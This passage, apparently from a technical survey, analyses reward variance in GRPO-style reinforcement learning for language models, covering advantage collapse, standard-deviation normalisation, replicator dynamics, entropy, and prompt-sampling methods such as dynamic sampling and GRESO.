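He and colleagues propose tracking the advantage collapse rate, the share of groups in a batch whose rewards have almost no spread:

$$\mathrm{ACR}=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big(\sigma_j<\tau\big)$$

N is the number of groups, σ_j is the standard deviation of the rewards in group j, and the indicator **1** equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The threshold τ is typically 10⁻⁶, so for pass-or-fail rewards the rate is the fraction of groups with zero variance. GRPO already calculates the standard deviations, so measuring the rate adds almost no computation.

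In the main experiments, He and colleagues trained six Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters for 500 steps, with eight answers per group. The average collapse rate ranged from 45 percent for the smallest model to 28 percent for the largest. In a separate test on programming problems, the rate was 41 percent. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, it was 40 percent, with 24.8 percent of groups all wrong and 15.2 percent all correct.

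That 40 percent is surprisingly high, because the 500 training problems were chosen from those this same model solved 30 to 50 percent of the time. If those success rates had been accurate and stayed constant, the mixed-group formula would give at most 6 percent zero-variance groups. The rates must have been rough estimates or moved toward zero and one during training. Problems that look moderately difficult before training may therefore not stay moderately difficult.

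He and colleagues then compared 245 setups, which combined five model sizes, seven levels of difficulty and seven group sizes. The average collapse rate over the first 100 steps had a correlation of −0.785 with final accuracy on MATH-500, a test set of 500 problems, and so accounted for 62 percent of the variation in accuracy. Accuracy was about 3 percentage points lower for each 10-point increase in the collapse rate.

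The collapse rate is thus a useful warning sign, but the comparison does not show how much the zero-variance groups themselves lowered accuracy. Smaller models had higher collapse rates and would probably have scored lower anyway. Comparing improvements in accuracy instead of final accuracy would have partly corrected for this. A low collapse rate is also not enough to ensure the best accuracy. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the rate from 46 to 8 percent, but accuracy was highest at temperatures between 0.3 and 0.5.

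The proposed remedy adds made-up rewards to a zero-variance group when calculating the group's mean and standard deviation. The real answers then all get the same negative advantage if they failed, or the same positive advantage if they succeeded. Average accuracy across seven benchmarks was 3.7 to 6.1 points higher than with standard GRPO.

However, the standard GRPO runs were a weak baseline. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, all six models scored lower after GRPO than before training. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B fell from 80.2 to 49.8 percent, and the remedy raised it only to 59.3 percent. Some of the gains may therefore have come from repairing a training setup that was harming the models.

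### What dividing by the standard deviation changes

Bay and Yearick work out exactly what GRPO's division by the standard deviation does to a mixed group with pass-or-fail rewards. If k of the G answers succeed, the update is

$$g=\sigma\,(\bar u_+-\bar u_-),\qquad \sigma=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

Here ū₊ and ū₋ are the averages of ∇log π over the sampled successes and failures. Without the division by σ, the multiplier is σ² instead of σ. The table shows this multiplier for a group of eight.

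| Successes in the group | With division (σ) | Without division (σ²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 7 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 3 or 5 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

When advantages are divided by the group's standard deviation, a group with one success has a multiplier about two-thirds as large as an evenly split group's, but a group with no successes has a multiplier of zero. Learning on a hard prompt therefore comes in occasional large updates separated by groups that contribute nothing.

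The division also changes how fast a policy improves in the idealized natural-gradient case, where the average reward rises at a rate equal to the reward variance. Dividing every advantage by σ divides that rate by σ as well, leaving the standard deviation:

$$\frac{dJ}{dt}=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(r)}{\sigma}=\sigma$$

For a pass-or-fail reward, the success rate p grows at p(1−p) without the division and at √(p(1−p)) with it. The time needed to go from 1 percent to 50 percent is

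$$\int_{0.01}^{0.5}\frac{dp}{p(1-p)}=\ln 99\approx4.6,\qquad \int_{0.01}^{0.5}\frac{dp}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=2\arcsin\sqrt{0.5}-2\arcsin\sqrt{0.01}\approx1.4$$

Part of the saving comes from taking larger steps. The standard deviation of a pass-or-fail reward is never more than 0.5, so dividing by it at least doubles the speed. Halving the learning rate to compensate would raise the time from 1.4 to 2.7 units, still well below 4.6. The rest of the saving comes from faster progress while successes are rare.

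Dividing by the group's standard deviation helps hard prompts much less when groups are small. With very large groups, the division multiplies the average update by 10 for a prompt with a 1 percent success rate and by 2 for one with a 50 percent success rate, so the harder prompt gains a factor of 5 relative to the other. With groups of eight, the multipliers are about 3.0 and 2.1, and the relative gain is only a factor of 1.4.

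The gain shrinks because the measured success rate in a mixed group of eight is always at least one in eight. At a true success rate of 1 percent, a success should have an advantage of 9.95 after dividing by the standard deviation, but the largest possible value in a group of eight is 2.65. For very easy prompts, correct answers in mixed groups get too large an advantage instead. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that dividing by the standard deviation rescales this bias without removing it.

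### Nearly equal rewards

Scores from a reward model are rarely exactly equal, so a group seldom has zero variance. The division can then make trivial differences look important. Suppose a reward model gives four answers a score of 0.500 and four a score of 0.501. The mean is 0.5005 and the standard deviation is 0.0005, so the advantages are

$$\frac{0.501-0.5005}{0.0005}=+1,\qquad \frac{0.500-0.5005}{0.0005}=-1$$

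Suppose four responses in a group of eight score 0.001 higher than the other four. If the update divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, this group gets the same advantages as one with four complete failures scored 0 and four complete successes scored 1. Without the division, the advantages would be ±0.0005 in the first group and ±0.5 in the second.

The constant ε does little to shrink updates from groups whose scores barely differ. He et al. show that the squared advantages in a group add up to Gσ²/(σ+ε)², and conclude that a group's influence vanishes as σ approaches zero. The formula is correct, but the influence falls substantially only once σ is about as small as ε. With ε = 0.0001, the advantages in the example would still be ±0.83. The collapse rate wouldn't count this group either, because its standard deviation of 0.0005 is far above the threshold of 10⁻⁶. If the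 scores differ because of wording or a noisy judge, the model makes a nearly full-sized update for no good reason.

### Should developers keep the division?

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) makes the best-known case for not dividing by the group's standard deviation. The paper calls the extra weight this division gives to very easy and very hard questions a difficulty bias. Its alternative, Dr. GRPO, still subtracts the group mean but removes this division and a separate division by answer length.

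The size of the bias follows from the ideal weight on each unit of improvement in the success rate p, which is 1/√(p(1−p)). This weight is 2 when p is 50 percent and 4.6 when p is 5 or 95 percent. Assuming very large groups, Bay and Yearick calculate that on Big-Math the division raises the share of the total gradient going to prompts with success rates below 10 or above 90 percent from 13.9 to 24.7 percent. In their simulation with groups of eight, the share rose only from 14.3 to 17.0 percent.

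Whether this is a bias depends on the goal. Dr. GRPO follows the gradient of the average success rate, so a gain of one percentage point counts equally on every prompt. With large groups, GRPO follows the gradient of 2 arcsin √p, where p is the success rate on a prompt, which gives more credit for a gain from 1 to 2 percent than for one from 50 to 51 percent. A developer who most wants progress on hard prompts may prefer that, but GRPO gives the same extra credit for a gain from 98 to 99 percent.

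The experiments in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* give little evidence about the effect of dividing by the standard deviation of rewards, because Dr. GRPO removes both that division and the division by answer length. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH and tested it on five benchmarks. With Dr. GRPO, answers stopped growing longer once the reward had leveled off, and incorrect answers were much shorter than with GRPO. One would expect these changes from removing the division by length.

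In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Yin and colleagues (2026) defend dividing by the standard deviation as a way to adapt the step size to each prompt. A gradient step is safe only while the slope stays roughly the same, so a sharply curved objective needs small steps. They prove that the curvature of a prompt's average reward is at most a constant times the reward variance at the current policy. Within the distance one step can cover, it is at most a constant times the standard deviation. The step can therefore be proportionally larger for a prompt with a low standard deviation, and the division makes it larger.

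The theorem compares guarantees on how quickly the gradients shrink during training. The guarantee with the division is better when 8/3 of the average standard deviation is less than 1, that is, when the average is below 0.375. A prompt's standard deviation is below 0.375 when its success rate is below about 17 percent or above about 83 percent. If every prompt stayed at a 50 percent success rate, the guarantee without the division would be better.

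The proof assumes exact gradients, one correct answer per question, fixed features for each answer and no interference between prompts. By assuming exact gradients, it ignores that a small group can miss the correct answer, which limits how much dividing by the standard deviation can help. Ge and colleagues also prove a version that allows some helpful interaction between prompts, but its guarantee weakens as the prompts' standard deviations become more unequal. Unequal standard deviations are the main reason to give prompts different step sizes, so the theorem does not settle whether the division helps in practice.

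Ge and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on easy and hard parts of GSM8K, with and without the division. Training accuracy was about the same for the first 100 steps. By step 300, it was about 95 percent with the division and 92 percent without it on easy questions, and about 85 and 78 percent on hard ones. When training ended at step 500, the division's advantage was 2 to 3 points on both. An estimate of curvature correlated with reward variance at 0.34 within the same step, which supports the proposed mechanism but leaves most of the variation in curvature unexplained.

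The division also did better on hard prompts in Bay and Yearick's simulation, which had 6,000 prompts, each with its own adjustable success rate. After 150 steps, the hardest quarter reached an average success rate of 99 percent with the division and 88 percent without it. Some of this lead may come from the larger steps. The simulated prompts also shared no parameters, so progress on one could not affect another.

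Results from other tests differ on how much the choice matters. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K for 80 steps. Standard GRPO reached 52.6 percent accuracy, while two runs of Dr. GRPO reached 52.9 and 54.4 percent. The difference between the methods was no larger than the variation between runs, though a longer run might have separated them.

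Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards mattered much more in *GDPO* (2026), which trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call tools, using one reward for correctness and another for format. Averaged over five runs, the model used the correct format 76 percent of the time when trained with the division and never when trained without it. Its accuracy was nearly the same, at 30.2 percent with the division and 29.3 percent without.

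## Does training use up its own reward variance?

As training makes better answers more probable, it also changes how much the policy's answers differ in reward. For one prompt, the reward variance is the sum of π_i(r_i − r̄)² over all possible answers. If the probabilities follow the replicator equation, dπ_i/dt = π_i(r_i − r̄), the variance changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\mathrm{Var}(r)=\sum_i\frac{d\pi_i}{dt}(r_i-\bar r)^2-2\frac{d\bar r}{dt}\sum_i\pi_i(r_i-\bar r)=\sum_i\pi_i(r_i-\bar r)^3$$

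The subtracted term is zero because deviations from the mean average to zero. This leaves the third central moment, which is positive when a few answers score far above the average and negative when a few score far below it. Selection therefore increases the variance while good answers are rare and reduces it once only a few bad ones remain.

In the earlier example, three answers with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The reward variance starts at 0.11. The third central moment is 0.051, so the variance at first rises at a rate of 0.051 per unit of time. It later falls toward zero as the probability of the best answer approaches 1.

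Ahmed and colleagues show that under selection alone, each cumulant of the reward distribution changes at a rate equal to the next one. The first three cumulants are the mean, the variance and the third central moment, so the mean changes at a rate equal to the variance, and the variance changes at a rate equal to the third central moment. Forecasting a whole run therefore requires the full distribution of rewards, not just its initial variance.

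A pass-or-fail reward is simpler, because the success rate p determines the whole distribution:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,p(1-p)=p(1-p)(1-2p)$$

The variance grows until half the answers succeed, then shrinks to zero.

### The S-shaped learning curve

The success rate grows at the rate p(1−p), which produces the logistic curve

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(t-t_0)}}$$

where t₀ is the time at which half the answers succeed. Progress is slow at first, fastest at t₀ and slow again near the top. The log-odds of success, ln(p/(1−p)), rise at a constant rate throughout. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses log-odds for this reason, since successive updates simply add up on that scale.

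Other update rules also produce an S-shaped curve but stretch it differently. The table compares four of them, assuming exact gradients. The ordinary-gradient case also gives each prompt its own adjustable log-odds, a simplification that Bay and Yearick and *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) both use.

| Update rule | Growth rate of p | Time from 1% to 10% | Time from 10% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gradient | p(1−p) | 2.4 | 2.2 |
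| Natural gradient, divided by the standard deviation | [p(1−p)]^{1/2} | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Ordinary gradient | [p(1−p)]² | 95 | 13 |
| Ordinary gradient, divided by the standard deviation | [p(1−p)]^{3/2} | 14 | 5.3 |

A higher learning rate shortens all the times in a row by the same factor, so the useful comparison is within rows. Under the ordinary gradient, a prompt's success rate is below 10 percent for 88 percent of the time it takes to reach 50 percent. An observer could easily mistake such a run for a failed one.

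The curves also differ near the ceiling, where the remaining gap shrinks exponentially on the logistic curve but roughly as 1/t, a power law, under the ordinary gradient. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fitted S-shaped curves to performance against computing time, and these also behave like power laws near the ceiling. Its S-curve predicted a final score of 0.645 for a run that leveled off near 0.65, whereas a pure power law fitted to runs of 1,500 to 50,000 GPU hours predicted 1.0. The match with the ordinary gradient is only suggestive, because a training run averages over prompts at different stages, and a wide enough mix of difficulties can produce a similar tail.

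In *Predictable GRPO*, Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026) explain the slow start without using variance. In their model, the average reward moves like a weight on a damped spring. The optimizer's momentum delays its response, and training on answers from a slightly outdated policy delays it further. Their curve fits the training rewards of three models with an R² of at least 0.91. But at the common momentum setting of 0.9, their formulas give a delay of only about ten steps when the answers come from the current policy, which is far too short to explain plateaus like the 450 steps that Sun and colleagues observed. Training from checkpoints with different success rates would distinguish the two explanations, because a slow start caused by low variance should shorten as the initial success rate rises toward one half.

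### A forecast across 318 runs

The largest test of a variance-based forecast comes from the November 2026 technical report on Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. Reflection AI wanted to predict the effects of reinforcement learning from measurements of the supervised starting model. The test covered Beam's alignment training, in which automatic checks, judges and reward models score answers for qualities such as safety, accuracy and helpfulness. The forecast uses the equation

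$$\frac{dR}{dt}=\kappa\eta\,\sigma_R$$

where R is the average reward, σ_R is the standard deviation of rewards within a group, and κη is a single constant for the training recipe. This is the rate derived earlier for the natural gradient with GRPO's division. Reward rises as long as answers still differ, and according to the report it levels off at the pass@k ceiling. Pass@k is the share of prompts that a model solves at least once in k attempts, so the ceiling is what the starting model achieves if someone keeps only its best answer.

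Reflection AI fitted κη on one completed run and used that value to predict the gain in each reward component across 318 post-training runs. The predictions correlated with the realized gains at 0.79, while the pass@k ceiling alone correlated with them at 0.46. The current spread of rewards therefore provides information about future gains beyond the remaining room for improvement.

A correlation measures whether larger predicted gains went with larger realized ones, so it can be high even if every prediction is double the realized gain. The equation also uses the length of the run to turn a rate into a gain, which may explain part of its advantage over the ceiling. All 318 runs share one developer's recipe, and the same constant would probably not suit a different optimizer or learning rate.

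A companion equation forecasts which behaviors will spread. Suppose a share q of answers use heavy markdown formatting, and their rewards average g within-group standard deviations above the rest. The mean advantage is then (1−q)g with the formatting and −qg without it. GRPO pushes each kind of answer in proportion to its share times its mean advantage. The two pushes are equal in size, κηgq(1−q), and opposite in direction, so the log-odds L of the behavior change at the rate

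$$\frac{dL}{dt}\approx 2\kappa\eta\,g\,q(1-q)$$

Behaviors with positive g become more common, those with negative g become less common, and those with g near zero stay as common as they were. Reflection AI estimated q and g from a few dozen scored groups before training began. With the κη from the reward forecast, the equation predicted whether a misbehavior would become more or less common under different reward functions. The developers used such predictions to design filters and reward changes that suppressed unnecessary markdown and template-heavy answers.

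A behavior can have a positive g even if no one meant to reward it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this using a small policy whose rewards depend on the quality of its actions, and a separate trait that is only correlated with quality. It uses the Price equation to track the trait during training.

The report derives both of Beam's equations from the same update, but they give different growth rates for the success rate when the reward is pass-or-fail. If success is the behavior, passing answers score 1/σ standard deviations above failing ones, and the behavior equation makes the success rate grow at 2κσ³. The reward equation gives κσ, which is twice as fast at a success rate of 50 percent and about 50 times as fast at 1 percent. The behavior equation follows the ordinary gradient and the reward equation the natural gradient. Fitting one constant can correct for a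 factor of two, but not for a factor that changes as the model improves. The reward equation is therefore least trustworthy for skills the starting model almost never shows.

### How fast does the spread shrink?

In Yu and colleagues' logs, described earlier, zero-variance groups become more common as training proceeds. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) reports the same trend in models that operate phone interfaces, both for groups whose rewards are all equal and for groups whose rewards have a standard deviation below 0.01.

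*TSPO* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions by searching, with five answers per group. Groups with all correct answers became more common during training, mostly replacing mixed groups, while groups with all wrong answers made up at least 40 percent of the total throughout. Training thus used up reward variance on questions the model could partly answer, and few of the hardest questions began to produce any.

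Variance can also disappear without the model improving. In *SEVA*, Yuan, Nian and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to judge whether a document supports a claim. At the start, about 37 percent of its answers earned the pass-or-fail reward, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.48 for a typical prompt. By step 350 the standard deviation within groups was about 0.05, yet the model was no better than before reinforcement learning. Under the replicator equation, the standard deviation could fall that far only if the success rate rose above 99 percent. The model may instead have settled on a single verdict for each claim, whether right or wrong.

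### Entropy and reward variance

Researchers more often track the policy's entropy, which measures how unpredictable its output is. It is the average of −log π, and in practice software averages it over tokens. In one run from *What Broke & Why*, a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps, and the agent stopped exploring.

*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025), by Cui, Zhang and colleagues, found a similar decline in eleven open models trained with three algorithms and no KL penalty. In the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of training, entropy fell by 73 percent and the models made 76 percent of their eventual gains. The relation between performance R and entropy H followed the curve

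$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

with a and b fitted for each model. Cui and colleagues conclude that a policy pays for performance with entropy and reaches its ceiling, b − a, when none is left.

Their explanation of the decline resembles the earlier formula for improvement. If the logits move at speeds v, differentiating the entropy gives

$$\frac{dH}{dt}=-\mathrm{Cov}(\log\pi,\,v)$$

Entropy falls when training mostly promotes choices that are already likely, and rises when it promotes rare ones. In the three-answer example, the better answers are the rarer ones, so entropy would rise at first under the natural gradient. Cui and colleagues measured the covariance during training and found it positive most of the time, which means that the more probable tokens usually also had higher advantages.

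Later work suggests that entropy usually falls in standard training but doesn't have to fall for the model to improve. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its initial level. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, kept rising and overtook that of the run without the bonus. Across checkpoints, the correlation between entropy and average accuracy ranged from −0.89 on a programming test to +0.63 on a test of following instructions. *Recipe* (2025), a guide to using Cui and colleagues' remedy in the training library verl, reports that limiting updates on the tokens with the highest covariance kept entropy more than ten times as high as in the baseline run. With Qwen2.5-32B, the remedy also raised the average score on seven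 math benchmarks from 45.8 to 52.2.

Entropy did not decline overall in Beam's separate training in coding, reasoning and tool use either. The average surprise of sampled tokens, an estimate of entropy, rose from 0.37 to 0.50. It rose from 0.63 to 0.69 for reasoning tokens and fell from 0.25 to 0.06 for final answers. Much of the overall rise must come from an increase in reasoning's share of the text, since the overall rise is larger than the rise for reasoning tokens.

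Entropy is a poor substitute for reward variance, because answers can differ in every respect except their score. The entropy of an answer y splits exactly into two parts:

$$H(y)=H(r)+H(y\mid r)$$

H(r) is the uncertainty about the reward, and H(y | r) is the variety among answers with the same reward. For a pass-or-fail reward, H(r) is at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats. A 300-token answer that averages 0.2 nats per token has 60 nats of entropy, so at least 98 percent of that entropy is variety among answers with the same reward.

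Entropy and reward variance can move in opposite directions. In the earlier case of 1,000 equally likely answers with only one correct, entropy is 6.9 nats and reward variance is about 0.001. If training raises the correct answer's probability to one half, entropy falls to 4.1 nats and reward variance rises to 0.25.

### Limits to selection in breeding

Selective breeding of animals and plants also uses up the variance it depends on. If each copy of an allele adds an amount a to a trait, and the allele has frequency q in a randomly mating population, the gene contributes 2q(1−q)a² to the additive variance, which has the same shape as p(1−p). As breeders select for a rare useful allele, its contribution to the variance grows, peaks at a frequency of one half, then falls to zero when every individual carries two copies. Once this has happened for all the genes involved, further selection has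 no effect on the trait. Progress can end sooner in a small breeding stock, because it loses some useful alleles by chance before selection can spread them. The collapse that Yuan and colleagues observed may resemble this chance loss of alleles.

Mutation can keep selection going, as in Ahmed and colleagues' model, where a population that receives both beneficial and harmful mutations never reaches equilibrium and keeps improving. Breeders can also add variation by crossing in new stock. Reflection AI did something similar to teach Beam to decline questions it could not answer. The starting policy almost never declined, so the developers first trained it on examples of which 66 percent were refusals to guess, and only then rewarded declining. Developers can also restore reward variance by changing the prompts. Even if all of a policy's answers to easy questions pass, its answers to harder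 ones may sometimes pass and sometimes fail.

### Does reinforcement learning only reweight existing answers?

If training only shifts probability among answers the starting model already gives, that model limits how far selection can go. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this is all training does. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on math, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva math benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model solved about 9 percent more problems within 128 attempts. Lucky guesses do not explain the result, because when Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the starting model's correct answers to 25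 grade-school problems it rarely solved, they found at least one sound solution for 24 of them.

Two later papers support this view. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identified 29 problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before training and right afterward. The starting model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. However, the paper also found a modest real gain in reasoning after longer training. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that making a starting model begin its answer with certain words reproduces much or sometimes all of the gain from reinforcement learning, though no such opening worked for Llama-3.1-8B.

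However, reweighting alone does not explain why the starting models score higher with many attempts. On a prompt used in training, the replicator equation never lowers the success rate, so it cannot lower pass@k. The losses on test problems must have another cause, most likely the parameters that test problems share with training prompts. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, model this as a choice among strategies. Training favors the strategies that succeed on the training prompts, and a test problem that needs a different strategy becomes harder.

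The experiments gave mixed results. After Qwen3-14B was trained on math, the share of math problems it solved within 1,024 attempts (pass@1024) mostly fell, but on a puzzle task called BoxNet, pass@1024 rose from 34 to 51 percent. The trained model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, down from 3.24, yet 12.7 percent of its answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the starting model's 16 answers to that question. Sixteen answers are too few to show that a strategy is new, because a strategy the starting model uses 5 percent of the time would be missing from all 16 answers 44 percent of the time. A rise in pass@1024 doesn't show that a strategy is new either, because if reweighting existing strategies raises the success rate per attempt from 0.05 to 0.5 percent, pass@1024 rises from 40 to 99 percent.

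*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) provides stronger evidence that training can go further. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe trained a small model from scratch on an artificial language in which short strings contract to single symbols, so they knew exactly what it had seen. They then rewarded it only for reaching the right final symbol. On the harder problems, the single-step contractions it had learned would not fit within the length limit. The starting model solved none of the 32 hardest test problems in 1,024 attempts at each, but after reinforcement learning it reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts.

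The trained model had learned to merge several steps into one valid shortcut. For example, given rules that turn "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a", it would turn "bae" directly into "a". Such shortcuts became common only after about 5,000 training iterations. Abdulsalam and colleagues got a similar result when they trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits. A model that fails all 1,024 attempts may still have a success rate as high as 0.3 percent, so these results do not prove that the models had no chance of finding the solutions before training.

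Evidence from inside the models is less decisive. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 internal features whose link to reasoning was undetectable early in training and clear by the end. The paper presents this as proof that training builds new abilities, but a feature could also have gone undetected early on because the behavior it supports was still rare.

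The result also depends on where training starts. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to an unfinished pretrained model and raised both pass@1 and pass@32. After supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning only sharpened the existing distribution. *Ring-Zero* (2026), a report on training with up to a trillion parameters, reports both that increasingly hard problems expanded the model's reasoning and that pretraining sets "a rigid upper bound".

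These positions are compatible if the upper bound applies to the steps a model knows and the expansion to how it combines them. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the starting model gets each one right with a probability of 0.3. It solves the whole problem about 6 times in a million, so 1,024 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If training on shorter problems raises the probability for each step to 0.9, the model solves the long problem 35 percent of the time. Reweighting steps the model already knew has then created reward variance on a prompt that had almost none, so a pass@k ceiling measured before training may not hold over a long run.

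## Which prompts and sampling methods keep reward variance available?

With the reward held fixed, developers can still choose which prompts the policy answers and how it samples the answers. These choices matter most for prompts where every answer fails, because the policy still has to learn to solve them but gets no gradient from them. When every answer to a prompt passes, the policy can't earn a higher reward on it, so the main loss is wasted computing time.

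### Replacing prompts that show no variance

*DAPO* uses dynamic sampling to fill each batch only with prompts that have both passing and failing answers. The policy writes a group of 16 answers to each prompt, and a checker scores them. The algorithm discards every group whose answers all pass or all fail, puts the rest in a buffer, and samples more prompts until the buffer holds a full batch, then updates the policy.

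DAPO added five techniques to GRPO in sequence while training Qwen2.5-32B. The last, dynamic sampling, gave the largest gain, raising accuracy on AIME 2024 from 42 to 50 percent. DAPO tested only one order, so the result doesn't show how much dynamic sampling would help on its own. Total training time hardly changed, because the model needed fewer updates and the longest answers already determined how long each batch took to generate.

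The discarded groups would have contributed nothing, so removing them doesn't change which prompts influence the policy. It increases the number of informative groups in each update but requires more sampling. If 80 percent of groups have zero variance, filling a batch takes five times as many answers.

Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *No Prompt Left Behind*, tested whether that tradeoff is worthwhile. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on MATH and Qwen3-8B-Base on the harder problems from *DAPO*. Accuracy in the table is averaged over six math benchmarks.

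| Model and method | Answers sampled | Updates | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, GRPO | 172,000 | 672 | 31.1 |
| 1.7B, dynamic sampling, same answers | 172,000 | 320 | 30.6 |
| 1.7B, dynamic sampling, same updates | 422,000 | 672 | 32.9 |
| 8B, GRPO | 541,000 | 1,056 | 49.9 |
| 8B, dynamic sampling, limited answers | 827,000 | 32 | 35.1 |
| 8B, dynamic sampling, same updates | 2,859,000 | 1,056 | 49.6 |

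The 8B model initially solved only about 2 percent of the problems in a batch, so dynamic sampling needed about 50 times the usual number of answers to fill one. Even with five times as many answers over the whole run, it did no better than GRPO. In *COPO*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) also found no benefit when both methods used the same amount of data. The two methods tied on a 3B model, and dynamic sampling was 1.4 points behind on a 7B model. The gain in *DAPO* may therefore depend on ample compute for sampling or on the recipe's other techniques.

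Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Act Only When It Pays*, reduce the cost by predicting which prompts will show no variance before the policy answers them. Their method, GRESO, skips a prompt with probability

$$P(\text{skip})=1-p_e^{\,z}$$

where z is the number of most recent attempts in a row that gave a zero-variance group, and p_e sets how readily the algorithm tries such prompts again. With p_e = 0.5, a prompt with three zero-variance groups in a row has an 87.5 percent chance of being skipped. No prompt is ever excluded for good. This matters because about 20 percent of prompts that had once shown no variance became useful again later.

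Zheng and colleagues report that over 90 percent of zero-variance prompts had also shown no variance in some earlier pass through the data. Chance alone could explain a figure that high. If 80 percent of prompts show no variance in each pass, 96 percent would by chance have shown none in at least one of two earlier passes. The measured savings are better evidence that these prompts can be predicted. Compared with dynamic sampling, GRESO made sampling up to 2.4 times as fast and the whole run up to twice as fast, with similar accuracy. In Le and colleagues' tests, it needed 36 percent fewer answers than dynamic sampling on the smaller model and 24 percent fewer on the larger one.

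### Favoring prompts of medium difficulty

The variance of a pass-or-fail reward peaks at a success rate of 50 percent, so some training curricula favor prompts near that level. *Prompt replay* (2026) keeps a buffer of the prompts expected to be most useful for learning, based on their recent success rates, and mixes them with new ones. It stores only the prompts, and the current policy generates new answers each time. The method greatly reduced the number of zero-variance prompts and reached high accuracy sooner than the baseline, but its accuracy then leveled off and the baseline caught up. One likely reason is that a policy improves fastest on prompts near 50 percent, so it would soon have mastered them without replay.

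Reward variance measures how fast the success rate on a prompt can improve now, but not how much it can still improve in total. A prompt with a 50 percent success rate can gain at most 50 percentage points, while one at 5 percent can gain 95. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* therefore gives more weight to prompts with low or even zero observed success, and finds that this particularly helps training from scratch. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps dynamic sampling but enlarges the advantages of rare correct answers to hard prompts.

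### Finding rare successes

When a policy succeeds on a prompt only occasionally, a large group of samples can reveal reward variance that a small group misses. Most prompts don't need a large group, though, so using one for every prompt is wasteful.

*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) varies the number of answers it samples per prompt. Suppose a batch has ten prompts with a success rate of 50 percent and one with a success rate of 1 percent. Sampling sixteen answers per prompt takes 176 in total, and the hard prompt has only a 15 percent chance of a mixed group, meaning one with both a success and a failure. Sampling each of the eleven prompts until its group is mixed takes about 130 answers on average.

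However, stopping at the first mixed result would raise the hard prompt's average observed success rate from 1 percent to about 4 percent, so an algorithm that uses that rate as a baseline needs a correction.

*Not All Rollouts are Useful* proposes generating many answers but training only on the subset whose rewards vary most. If two of 64 answers pass and the algorithm keeps eight, it keeps both successes and six failures. Generating answers is easy to spread across machines, but updating the model takes much more memory and communication, so training on fewer answers reduces the resources needed. The method can't help if all 64 answers fail, because their rewards don't vary.

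Changing the sampling temperature can also produce more varied rewards. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) sets each prompt's temperature based on that prompt's history, and reports better average and majority-vote accuracy in math. Setting it per prompt may matter, because raising the temperature for all prompts worsened training in Razin and colleagues' NarrativeQA experiments.

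A failed answer may still start well. When all answers to a prompt fail, *ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) splits them into steps, picks the opening passage that the model wrote with the least average uncertainty, and has the model continue from it in a later batch. Only the newly written tokens affect the update.

The success rate from scratch is an average over all the openings the policy might write, so at least one opening must do at least as well as that average. But if the overall success rate is exactly zero, it is also zero from every opening. Choosing a good opening is also hard. Uncertainty was the best of the 21 measures that Hu and colleagues tried, but its correlation with later success across 600 openings was only −0.23. Used alone on Qwen3-1.7B, the method raised average accuracy by 0.9 points and lowered pass@16 by 1.2.

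Hints can also come from a stronger model, and *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) puts them in the prompt. They can turn a prompt that the policy always fails into one it sometimes solves, but the policy must then learn to succeed without them.

### Starting from zero reward

Prakash and Buvanesh tested what works when even the hints in a model's own answers are missing. The table lists the four algorithms that failed on the graph task with ten branches of ten nodes, described earlier.

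| Algorithm | Intended advantage | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | None; the standard comparison | No reward, so no update from the reward |
| VinePPO | Judges each step by how often the model succeeds when it continues from there | No continuation succeeded, so every step scored zero |
| Rewarding Progress | Judges steps by how often another model succeeds from there | Weak judges gave no signal; stronger ones led to repetitive text |
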